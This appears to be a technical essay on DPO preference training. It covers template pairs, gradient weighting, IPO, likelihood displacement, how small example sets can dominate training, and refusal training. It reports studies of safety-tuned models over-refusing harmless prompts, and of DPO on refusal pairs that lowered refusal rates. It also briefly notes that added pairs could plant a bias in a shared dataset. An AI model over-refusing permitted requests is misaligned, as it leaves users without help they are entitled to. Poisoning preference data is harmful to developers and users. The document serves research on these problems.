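Template pairs usually have a large contrast and little random label noise, so training on them is more likely to make the parameters too large than to shrink them too much. Deng and colleagues point out that if the data can be separated perfectly, increasing the weights always reduces the loss further, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. The first word alone separates the answers in source A, so a fast-falling loss wouldn't show that the model has learned to recognise false claims.

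A negative implicit margin in a corpus often points to a wrong label, which is a good reason to drop the pair. But with template pairs, it can show a habit the author wants to change. Suppose earlier preference training has made a model more likely to agree that lightning never strikes twice. The lightning pair then has a negative implicit margin, though its label is certainly right. The combined margin would rank this pair low, but the author should check the facts and keep it.

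The results on extreme gaps suggest using plausible rejected answers. A rejected answer such as "Yes, that's right. Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is useful if the model gives answers like it. An absurdly servile answer would widen the gap, but the model might learn only to avoid a kind of servility it never shows. Sampling the rejected answer from the model avoids this problem, and it doesn't have to be the worst sample.

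Most of the effort should go into the chosen answer, since a large margin over the rejected answer doesn't make up for a chosen answer that is worse than what the model would write itself. Before training, the pair's author can compare the chosen answer with several of the model's own good answers. If one of those is better, it should replace the chosen answer.

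## How strongly each pair moves the model

The choice of pairs determines what a model can learn, but some pairs change its weights far more than others during training. The gradient of the DPO loss gives each pair's contribution to the update at each training step. It also helps explain how a few template pairs can affect the model more than a large corpus does, and why training can make a good chosen answer less probable.

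### Reading the gradient

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta$ is the implicit margin. Its derivative with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m_\theta)$. The reference model never changes, so the margin depends on the weights only through the log-probabilities that the trained model gives to the two answers. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent on the pair is

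$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ and the constant $\beta$ scale every pair's step equally. The bracketed term sets the step's direction, raising the chosen answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the pair's weight, and Qi and colleagues based their case for small gaps on it.

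| Implicit margin | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the pair | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.018 |

A pair that the model learns early therefore soon has little further effect on the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

We can estimate how quickly a pair goes quiet by assuming that the bracket stays constant. The margin then grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, and in suitable units of training time $t$ it satisfies

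$$m + e^m = 1 + t$$

Reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4 units, and reaching 4 takes 57.6. Going from 2 to 4 therefore takes about six times as many units as reaching 2.

The two terms in the bracket also change at different speeds. For a token with probability $p$, a small rise in its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times as much. The upward push on the logit of a chosen token at 95% is therefore only 0.05, while the downward push on the logit of a rejected token at 1% is still 0.99. The same pair weight multiplies both pushes, so late in training most of the remaining push can come from the rejected answer.

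Many developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If the gradients from all the pairs shrink together, Adam partly compensates and the steps stay sizeable. In a mixed dataset, pairs whose gradients shrink still lose influence relative to the others.

### Why similar pairs add up

Each pair pushes the weights in its own direction, and the total step is the sum of these pushes, so opposing pushes cancel. Ten fillings of one template push in nearly the same direction, so together they push about ten times as hard as one filling, even though they amount to little more than one piece of independent evidence by the effective sample size described earlier.

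As a toy calculation, suppose a developer trains on sources A and B together, and each pair contributes either +1 or −1 unit in one shared direction, such as "contradict the user". All 200 template pairs contribute +1. The net contribution of the 6,000 corpus pairs depends on how evenly they split between +1 and −1.

| Pairs | Total in the shared direction |
|---|---|
| 200 template pairs, all aligned | 200 |
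| 6,000 corpus pairs with random signs | Typically about 77 either way |
| 6,000 corpus pairs, 51% one way and 49% the other | 120, give or take 77 |
| 6,000 corpus pairs, 55% one way and 45% the other | 600, give or take 77 |

The 77 is the square root of 6,000, because the typical size of a sum of random signs grows with the square root of their number. The template pairs are only 3% of the mixture, but they outweigh a random corpus and usually one that leans 2% against them. A lean of 3.3% cancels them, and a lean of 10% gives the corpus three times their effect. Source B consists entirely of requests with a false belief, so its pairs could easily lean that far towards correction.

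The calculation assumes that all pairs push equally hard, that the corpus pairs are independent of each other, and that every template pair points in exactly the same direction. It also describes only the first step, when all the weights are 0.50. As the model moves in the template direction, pairs that agree with the templates lose weight and pairs that disagree gain it. If the corpus is evenly split, this continues until the 3,200 agreeing pairs and the 3,000 opposing pairs balance, at a margin of

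$$m = \log\frac{3200}{3000} \approx 0.065$$

This corresponds to a preference probability of only 51.6%. The templates set the direction, but the model barely moves.

The outcome is quite different if the corpus has no bearing on the shared direction. Few answers to requests for a party schedule open with "Yes" or "No", so the corpus has almost no effect on the choice between them, and the templates can keep pushing the model unopposed. By this reasoning, a small template set has the most influence over features that rarely vary within corpus pairs, including shortcuts that its author never noticed. Real pairs fall between these extremes, because a network can often fit an opposing pair through some other difference between its answers. Experiments are needed to show whether the templates dominate in practice.

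Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, derive a more exact account for answers of a single token. They treat the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that it computes from the text so far, as quantities that training can adjust freely. Take one pair with prompt $x$ and chosen token $y_w$, and a second pair with prompt $\tilde x$, chosen token $\tilde y_w$ and rejected token $\tilde y_l$. The second pair's push on the log-probability of $y_w$ is proportional to its own weight and to

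$$\big(\mathbb{1}[y_w=\tilde y_w]-\mathbb{1}[y_w=\tilde y_l]+\pi_\theta(\tilde y_l\mid x)-\pi_\theta(\tilde y_w\mid x)\big)\; h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $h_x \cdot h_{\tilde x}$ is the inner product of the two prompts' embeddings. Prompts in the same wording probably have similar embeddings, which makes this product large.

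Suppose both pairs prefer "No" to "Yes", and the model currently answers the first prompt with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10%. The first factor is then $1 + 0.9 - 0.1 = 1.8$, so the second pair strongly helps the first. Once the model answers "No" 95% of the time and "Yes" 5%, the factor falls to 0.1.

If the claim in the second pair were true, an author would reverse the pair's labels, and the factor at the start would become −1.8. The formal reason for including equal numbers of true and false claims in a template set is that the pushes through the shared wording then cancel. The remaining push comes from differences between the embeddings of true and false claims.

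There is some direct evidence that a pair affects more than its two answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, but hardly changed the probability of unrelated answers. That test compared answers to the same prompt, so it is only indirect evidence of transfer between different prompts.

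### Pairs that always have the same winner

In source A, no pair prefers the false claim. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that such consistency makes DPO overfit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one answer is certain to win only if its reward is infinitely higher than the other's. The optimal model then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

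When no pairs have contrary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite and $\beta$ does not limit how far the model eventually moves. If 10% of otherwise identical pairs have the opposite label, the best margin is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, and $\beta$ sets how far the model must move to reach it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to DPO implicitly maximising the log-odds of winning. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, so the objective keeps rewarding tiny improvements on pairs the model has already learned.

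Corpus pairs are vulnerable too. If the better of two answers wins 80% of the time, three independent judges will all prefer it in 51% of cases, and the labels will then show no disagreement. Many corpora have only one label per pair, which can never show disagreement. Contradictions between similar corpus pairs usually restrain the model. A network could escape this restraint by memorising individual pairs, but a template set without contradictions doesn't impose it in the first place.

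According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF may be less affected because in practice the reward model doesn't fit the preferences perfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model still has some effect. DPO omits the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

No developer trains for an infinite time, so the number of epochs (passes through the data) matters. With batches of 32, one epoch takes about 7 steps for source A and 188 for source B. A developer who wants the same number of steps from both has to repeat the templates nearly 30 times. If the first epoch brings a template pair's margin to 1, the growth formula above gives the following values with $\beta = 0.1$:

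| Epochs | Implicit margin | Rise in log-odds of chosen against rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 44 |

These figures are illustrative, and Adam would probably make the later growth faster. The weights fall, but the model keeps moving away from the reference long after it orders the pairs correctly.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. Write $h$ for the rise in the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one, relative to the reference model, so that DPO's implicit margin is $\beta h$. For each pair, IPO minimises

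$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The target is finite. With $\tau = 0.1$, each pair should reach a rise of 5 and stop there. The next table compares the two methods at $\beta = \tau = 0.1$, with each push as a share of that method's own initial push. A negative value means that the loss pulls the pair back towards the reference.

| Rise in log-odds, $h$ | DPO | IPO |
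|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 76% | 0% |
| 10 | 54% | −100% |
| 40 | 4% | −700% |

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers and one is always preferred, the optimal IPO model gives the preferred answer a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$. This is 99% for $\tau = 0.1$, 62% for $\tau = 1$ and 51% for $\tau = 10$. The optimal DPO model gives it a probability of 100% in all three cases.

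The supporting experiments were very small. One had three possible answers, with each pair compared once and one answer winning both of its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to that answer at every strength of regularisation tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference when regularisation was strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left training a language model to future work.

The theoretical advantage may not produce better models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the usual significance level by the number of tests, so it can miss small improvements. IPO's finite target is still attractive for a template set, since the pairs almost never contradict each other and the developer may want many epochs. But the target is the same for every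 pair, so a model trained with IPO will learn a shortcut as readily as the intended lesson, up to that target.

### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They produced both outcomes with very little data. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output one token indicating agreement or disagreement. After SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

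| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

In the last row, variants of the same word with different spacing or capitals gained, which is harmless. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, and words with the opposite meaning gained.

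A toy model with two dimensions shows how this can happen. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden embedding and a vector for that token, called its unembedding. Suppose the unembeddings are $(1,0)$ for "No", $(2,1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,0)$ for "Yes". The first number might represent negation and the second emphasis. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, $(-1,-1)$. Adding this difference once changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes".

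The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 2, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. If "Yes" was initially more probable than "Never", "No" also loses probability. The two preferred and rejected vectors share a negative component, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the meaning that the author wanted to keep. (In a real model the unembeddings change as well, which helps the chosen token.)

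#### The CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2 = H_w \cdot (H_l - H_w)$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The score is zero if the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$ are equal, negative if $H_l$ is half of $H_w$, and positive if $H_l$ points the same way as $H_w$ but is 20% longer. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between individual embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score.

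Two goals conflict for the lightning pair. Its rejected answer is shorter than the chosen one, which should keep the score low. Adding a false detail to the rejected answer removes the length shortcut but will probably raise the score. The author should still remove the shortcut, but also check during training whether the chosen answer's probability falls.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, taken from five points between the lowest and highest scores. The groups ranked in exactly the same order by CHES as by displacement. The chosen answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the low-scoring ones. They found similar results on a second dataset and with IPO instead of DPO, so IPO's finite target for the margin doesn't prevent displacement.

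When they sorted the pairs by edit distance instead, the pattern disappeared, and the chosen answers gained probability in nearly all the groups. Earlier work had shown in controlled settings that pairs with few edits can cause displacement. But edit distance only counts changes in the text. Inserting "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse an answer, and two refusals that share hardly any words may have very similar embeddings in the model. CHES probably does better because it uses these embeddings.

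#### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from a model for each unsafe prompt. If only one was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose. The models already refused most of the prompts, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

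After DPO on these pairs, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. Training had moved probability away from the preferred refusals and towards harmful answers, although the training data was meant only to encourage refusal.

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, using a version of CHES that adjusts for length. Refusal rates rose instead of falling, and they rose more than when the researchers kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer generally had lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from the simpler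 rule of keeping only mixed pairs, but that rule would need to be tested separately.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful. DPO often improves general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable, and they did not test whether filtering by CHES helps there.

#### Near-identical template answers

The danger of a template pair depends more on how similar its answers are in meaning than in wording. "Yes, that's right" and "No, that's a myth" have a small edit distance but opposite meanings, like the harmless last row of the token experiment. A template for gentler corrections, which prefers "I'm afraid that's a myth" to "No, that's a myth", is riskier. Both answers correct the user, so training could make corrections less probable and agreement more probable, which would bring back the sycophancy. Filling the template hundreds of times would repeat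 this effect with each pair.

The author can avoid this by using agreement as the rejected answer and putting the gentle wording in the chosen one. The small edits recommended earlier still help with credit assignment if they change the part of the answer that matters. Logging the chosen answers' log-probabilities will reveal displacement, but only sampling from the model will show which answers became more likely instead.

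Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. Ren and Sutherland proposed a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an improbable answer moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. Razin and colleagues reply that this can't be the full explanation. They prove that, in the linear model Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the prompt's embedding stays fixed, the upward push on the chosen token always prevents its probability from falling. *Suan* (2026) attributes displacement to the difference of gradients that most methods of this family share, while *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) endorses the link to pairs whose answers the model represents similarly.

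Several remedies change the loss instead of the data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a term that encourages a higher probability for the chosen answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) targets the push on rejected answers that are already very improbable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, DPO with an added SFT term kept the chosen answers' implicit reward between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. The SFT term appears to have kept the chosen answers' probabilities stable, though there was no run without it for comparison. Nearly all of the margin came from making the rejected answers less probable, so the model may have learned more about what to avoid than about what to write.

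### A convergence result that favours large margins

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, approach the choice of pairs through the speed of training. They recommend pairs whose answers differ greatly both in reward and in the probabilities that the current model gives them. Let $\gamma$ be the share of possible pairs that meet both conditions, and $\mu$ how often the developer samples such a pair compared with uniform sampling. In the notation used here, their bound on the smallest squared gradient during training is

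$$\min_t \lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}^*}{\sum_t \alpha_t} \;+\; 2\beta^2\,(1+\mu\gamma c_0)\,G^2\,\frac{\sum_t \alpha_t^2}{\sum_t \alpha_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $G$ limits the size of a single gradient, and $\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}^*$ is the distance between the initial loss and its minimum. The constant $c_0$ lies between −1 and 0. A smaller bound means that training is sure to reach a flat part of the loss sooner.

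If $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c_0 = -0.9$, the factor in brackets is 0.82 with uniform sampling. Sampling the favoured pairs three times as often lowers it to 0.46. But Su and colleagues restrict $\mu$ to values between 0 and 1, which means sampling these pairs less often than uniformly. That would raise the factor, contrary to their conclusion, so the argument seems to need $\mu$ above 1.

Even with that correction, the bound concerns only the gradient, not the quality of the answers. A pair with a large positive margin has a small gradient because the model has already learned it, but a model that has overfitted its data also has a small gradient. The bound therefore can't distinguish useful learning from saturation. Deng and colleagues' experimental results with the combined margin support their advice better than the bound does.

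The advice is also hard to apply to a new template set. At the first step every implicit margin is zero, so no pair meets the second condition. After a few epochs most template pairs will meet it, but by then their weights are low. Sampling them more often would tighten the bound but teach the model little new.

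## When a small set of examples sets the model's behaviour

According to the gradient calculation, 200 template pairs can outweigh 6,000 corpus pairs on a feature that rarely varies in the corpus. To check this in a trained model, a developer can measure how often the small set's behaviour or wording appears on prompts unlike its own. The set dominates if that rate is out of proportion to its share of training.

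### Putting a number on dominance

Let $f$ be the small set's share of the training data. Let $a_1$ be how often the behaviour appears on prompts unlike those in the set, and $a_0$ the same rate for a model trained on the remaining data alone. Then

$$D = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{f}$$

A model that has learned exactly when the behaviour applies has a $D$ of zero on prompts where it doesn't. A model that ignored the prompt and produced the behaviour as often as it occurs in training would have a $D$ of about 1, so values well above 1 indicate dominance.

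Sources A and B together have 6,200 pairs, and 3.2% of them are templates. Suppose the developer tests the model on 1,000 ordinary requests that contain no false belief. The model wrongly "corrects" the user in 0.5% of its replies after training on the corpus alone, and in 12% after training on the mixture. That is an increase of 11.5 percentage points, so $D$ is $11.5 / 3.2$, or 3.6.

A high value is desirable on some prompts. For example, the developer wants the model to correct a false belief hidden in a request for a party schedule, even though no template looks like that. But the model should not correct a user who was right. The developer therefore needs two test sets, one for wanted spread and one for unwanted spread. Few published studies report everything needed for this calculation, so most of the evidence is less precise.

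### A reward for one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit of ChatGPT to the training of one optional personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language.

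Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of the replies ChatGPT users received but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. The 2.5% is not a share of the training data. The two figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per reply with Nerdy as without it, but they don't establish whether the habit spread from Nerdy to other replies.

OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, but its audit compared answers to the same task, much as a preference pair does. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with those words. OpenAI wanted a playful style, and mentioning creatures was an easy way to produce it.

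OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training progressed, creature mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt, which is evidence that the habit spread. We would expect this if training had raised a creature word's log-odds by the same amount everywhere, because such a shift multiplies all small probabilities by about the same factor. To use invented figures, mentions might triple from 3% to 9% of Nerdy replies and from 0.04% to 0.12% of other replies, where they would still be rare.

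The habit then entered later training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as SFT examples, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the two words more than GPT-5.4 had, so by then the habit no longer depended on the original reward.

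OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI also added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI's account of where the habit came from is persuasive, but it doesn't give the share of training that used the Nerdy reward, so we can't calculate $D$. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would have tested the cause directly.

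*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that picked up a trait from the scores of the model that judged it. The part of the reward that differed between judges made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. Removing that part ended the transfer in both settings tested, although training changed the model as much as before. A small part of a reward can therefore transmit a trait while the rest trains the model on the task. The effect can also depend on wording. In one setting, the trait transferred in reverse with the original wording of the judge's preference but not with two paraphrases.

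### Traces on unrelated text

A small set can also affect how a model processes unrelated text before any change is obvious in its answers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The models were fine-tuned on examples, not preference pairs.

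They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations, the vectors that a model computes internally for each token. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in a middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{i,j}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation at position $j$ of text $i$, and $h^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,j}$ is the original model's. If fine-tuning affected the model only on the topic it was fine-tuned on, this average would contain little information about that topic.

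Minder and colleagues translated the average activation difference into the tokens it most resembled, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. They also added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it responded to an unrelated prompt. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model fine-tuned on financial text wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

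These traces were much easier to find than any change in the answers. An investigating agent built on GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models when it had the traces and could send five prompts, but only 39% when it had no traces and could send 50. A trace is not dominance as defined above, because that definition concerns what the model writes. It shows that the topic is active where it is irrelevant, and that steering the model in the same direction can make it write about the topic.

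Minder and colleagues think the cause is a concept shared by all the training samples. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, without waiting for evidence that the text is about baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the trace with the original model's value:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

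The matrix $P$ keeps only the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the trace was useful there. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, which is a sign of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at this, but its activations had changed so much that replacing other directions also did harm.

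#### Diluting the traces

If a shared concept causes the traces, unrelated data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 false-fact documents with up to 80,000 samples of web pretraining text. Even 4,000 samples reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the investigating agents on average no longer identified the purpose of the training. With twice as much web text as documents, adding the difference to the activations had almost no effect beyond the baseline, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

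Diluting the false-fact documents with 4,000 web samples removed the traces almost completely in Llama 3.2 1B, but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. That belief weakened less in the other two models. Using fewer false-fact documents gave a similar trade-off.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing chat data into the training of deliberately biased models made the models' written reasoning less natural, with both DPO and SFT. Models trained on the chat data alone had similar naturalness scores, so the bias training was not the cause.

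Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many topics, left few or no traces in the experiments by Minder and colleagues. Source A is closer to the narrow case, because every prompt contains a false claim and every chosen answer corrects it. Adding the true claims recommended earlier would help, because the examples would no longer all share that concept, and it wouldn't bring in unrelated data. It is unknown whether 200 preference pairs would leave a trace, and the false-fact sets were 200 times as large.

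### A few hundred pairs about formatting

The closest evidence about template pairs comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took UltraFeedback pairs whose answers' scores differed by more than 1 and removed every pair that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the chosen one had the format, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the resulting data.

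They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of answers that again differed only in format. A model with no preference would pick the formatted answer half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model picked it. The rows with added pairs combine two series of runs, one with pairs about bold text and one with pairs about lists.

| Training data | Picks bold text | Picks lists |
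|---|---|---|
| Corpus with the format removed | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| plus 0.14% format pairs | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| plus 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| plus 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| plus 1.40% | no result | 79.5 |
| Corpus with all formats left in | 89.0 | 92.5 |

The full corpus had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most 100 pairs and 0.70% at most 500. About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. Bold text needed more, since its change at 0.14% was within the standard error, which is about 3.5 points with 200 test pairs. At 0.70%, the preference for lists had risen by 26.5 points.

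The experiment's design made it easy for the added pairs to have such a large effect, because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had removed every corpus pair that could have taught the reward model anything about the format. As the last row shows, the ordinary corpus on its own produced an equally strong preference for bold text and a stronger one for lists. The result shows that the added pairs can fill a gap in the data, but it doesn't show that they can overrule a corpus that teaches the opposite.

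The test pairs also came from the same recipe as the added ones. The better evidence of spread is what happened next, when Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used the reward models to label answers to UltraFeedback prompts and trained a language model on the result with DPO. On AlpacaEval questions, this model used bold text and lists more than it had before, and the reward model with extra bold pairs produced a stronger habit of bold text. Training in several rounds, with fresh answers each time, amplified the habits further. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the model was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 pairs in a single pass. (The reward model without any format pairs also increased both habits, so the added pairs explain only part of the change.)

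Anyone who can add pairs to a shared preference dataset could use the same effect to plant a bias on purpose.

### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, did a similar experiment with SFT. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. Harmful output from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

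With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model gave overly cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The safety examples made up only 9% of the training set. The model still answered ordinary instructions with no alarming words as usual. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few harmless look-alikes for the model to learn the difference.

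In the same study, the model complied with harmful test instructions more often when the safety examples were questions ("How do I break into a house?") than when they were instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The harmful intent was the same, but the training carried over less well to a different sentence form. The effect of a small set can therefore generalise too widely along one surface feature and too narrowly along another.

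These results are old and the models are weak by current standards, but the problem persists. Neuwinger and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on refusals made all three models they tested refuse more harmless prompts. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report that one version of their Brazilian Portuguese model refused half of 34 harmless test requests when general data made up only a tenth of its safety training.

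### When training succeeds and the answers stay the same

Menezes and colleagues tried three times to teach refusals with DPO before turning to SFT, and all three attempts failed. The first two used only safety pairs, so dilution by other preference data can't explain those failures.

The first attempt used pairs from the harmful part of an existing Portuguese collection, with no answers from the model itself. The model over-optimised on the pairs and became no safer. The third attempt used a newer version of the model, about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers prepared by other developers, and a second public dataset, but had the same outcome.

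The second attempt followed the usual advice most closely. It used on-policy pairs, with a good refusal as the chosen answer and the model's own harmful reply as the rejected one, and had two rounds, both with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Training steps | 24 | 153 |
| Share of training pairs ordered correctly | 56% | about 100% |
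| Average implicit margin | 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Refusals on 16 new harmful prompts | no effect | 0 |

After the second round, the model ordered nearly every training pair correctly, yet it refused none of the new harmful prompts and none of four prompts from its training data. Rounding can erase a small update when a developer merges it into the original weights, but Menezes and colleagues ruled out this cause by testing the update unmerged.

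An implicit margin has no maximum, so it cannot be perfect, although they describe it that way. A margin of 1.03 corresponds to a preference probability of 74%. Accuracy had reached its maximum, but it measures only whether the margin is above zero.

#### What the margin leaves out

Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to how training measures the two answers. Training uses teacher forcing, which feeds each finished answer to the model and computes the probability of every token given the ones before it. The later tokens of a refusal therefore get their probabilities as if the refusal had already begun, whereas in real use the model has to begin it. If the first token is "Sure", the probability of the rest of the refusal no longer matters.

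The gap between the two can be large. In their figures, the implicit reward of the chosen answers was +0.85, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means that their log-probability rose by 8.5. A typical refusal from the training set became about 5,000 times as probable, while its rejected counterpart fell to about a sixth of its former probability. The chosen answers gained probability, so this was not likelihood displacement.

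Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens and the model opens with its first token 1% of the time. If the gain of 8.5 is spread evenly, each token becomes 24% more probable, so the refusal's opening goes from 1% to 1.2% and the model still complies almost every time. If training had put the gain on the first token instead, just over half of it would have made that opening certain. Both outcomes give the chosen answer the same reward, so a developer can't tell which one occurred from the average over a whole answer.

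Menezes and colleagues add that the model had a strong prior tendency to comply and that the dataset was small. The tendency is consistent with the calculation, because a lower starting probability needs a larger change. The dataset's size is a less convincing explanation, because the third attempt failed with at least 28,000 pairs. However, those pairs came from elsewhere, and that attempt may have failed for another reason.

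Too little training is another possible explanation. The second attempt trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and adapters usually need higher learning rates than full models do. Bianchi and colleagues trained adapters on SFT data with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the higher of the two rates here. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, a margin of about 1 is modest, and more training might have changed the first token as well.

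The test was also too small to rule out a weak effect. With no refusals in 16 prompts, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 20%.

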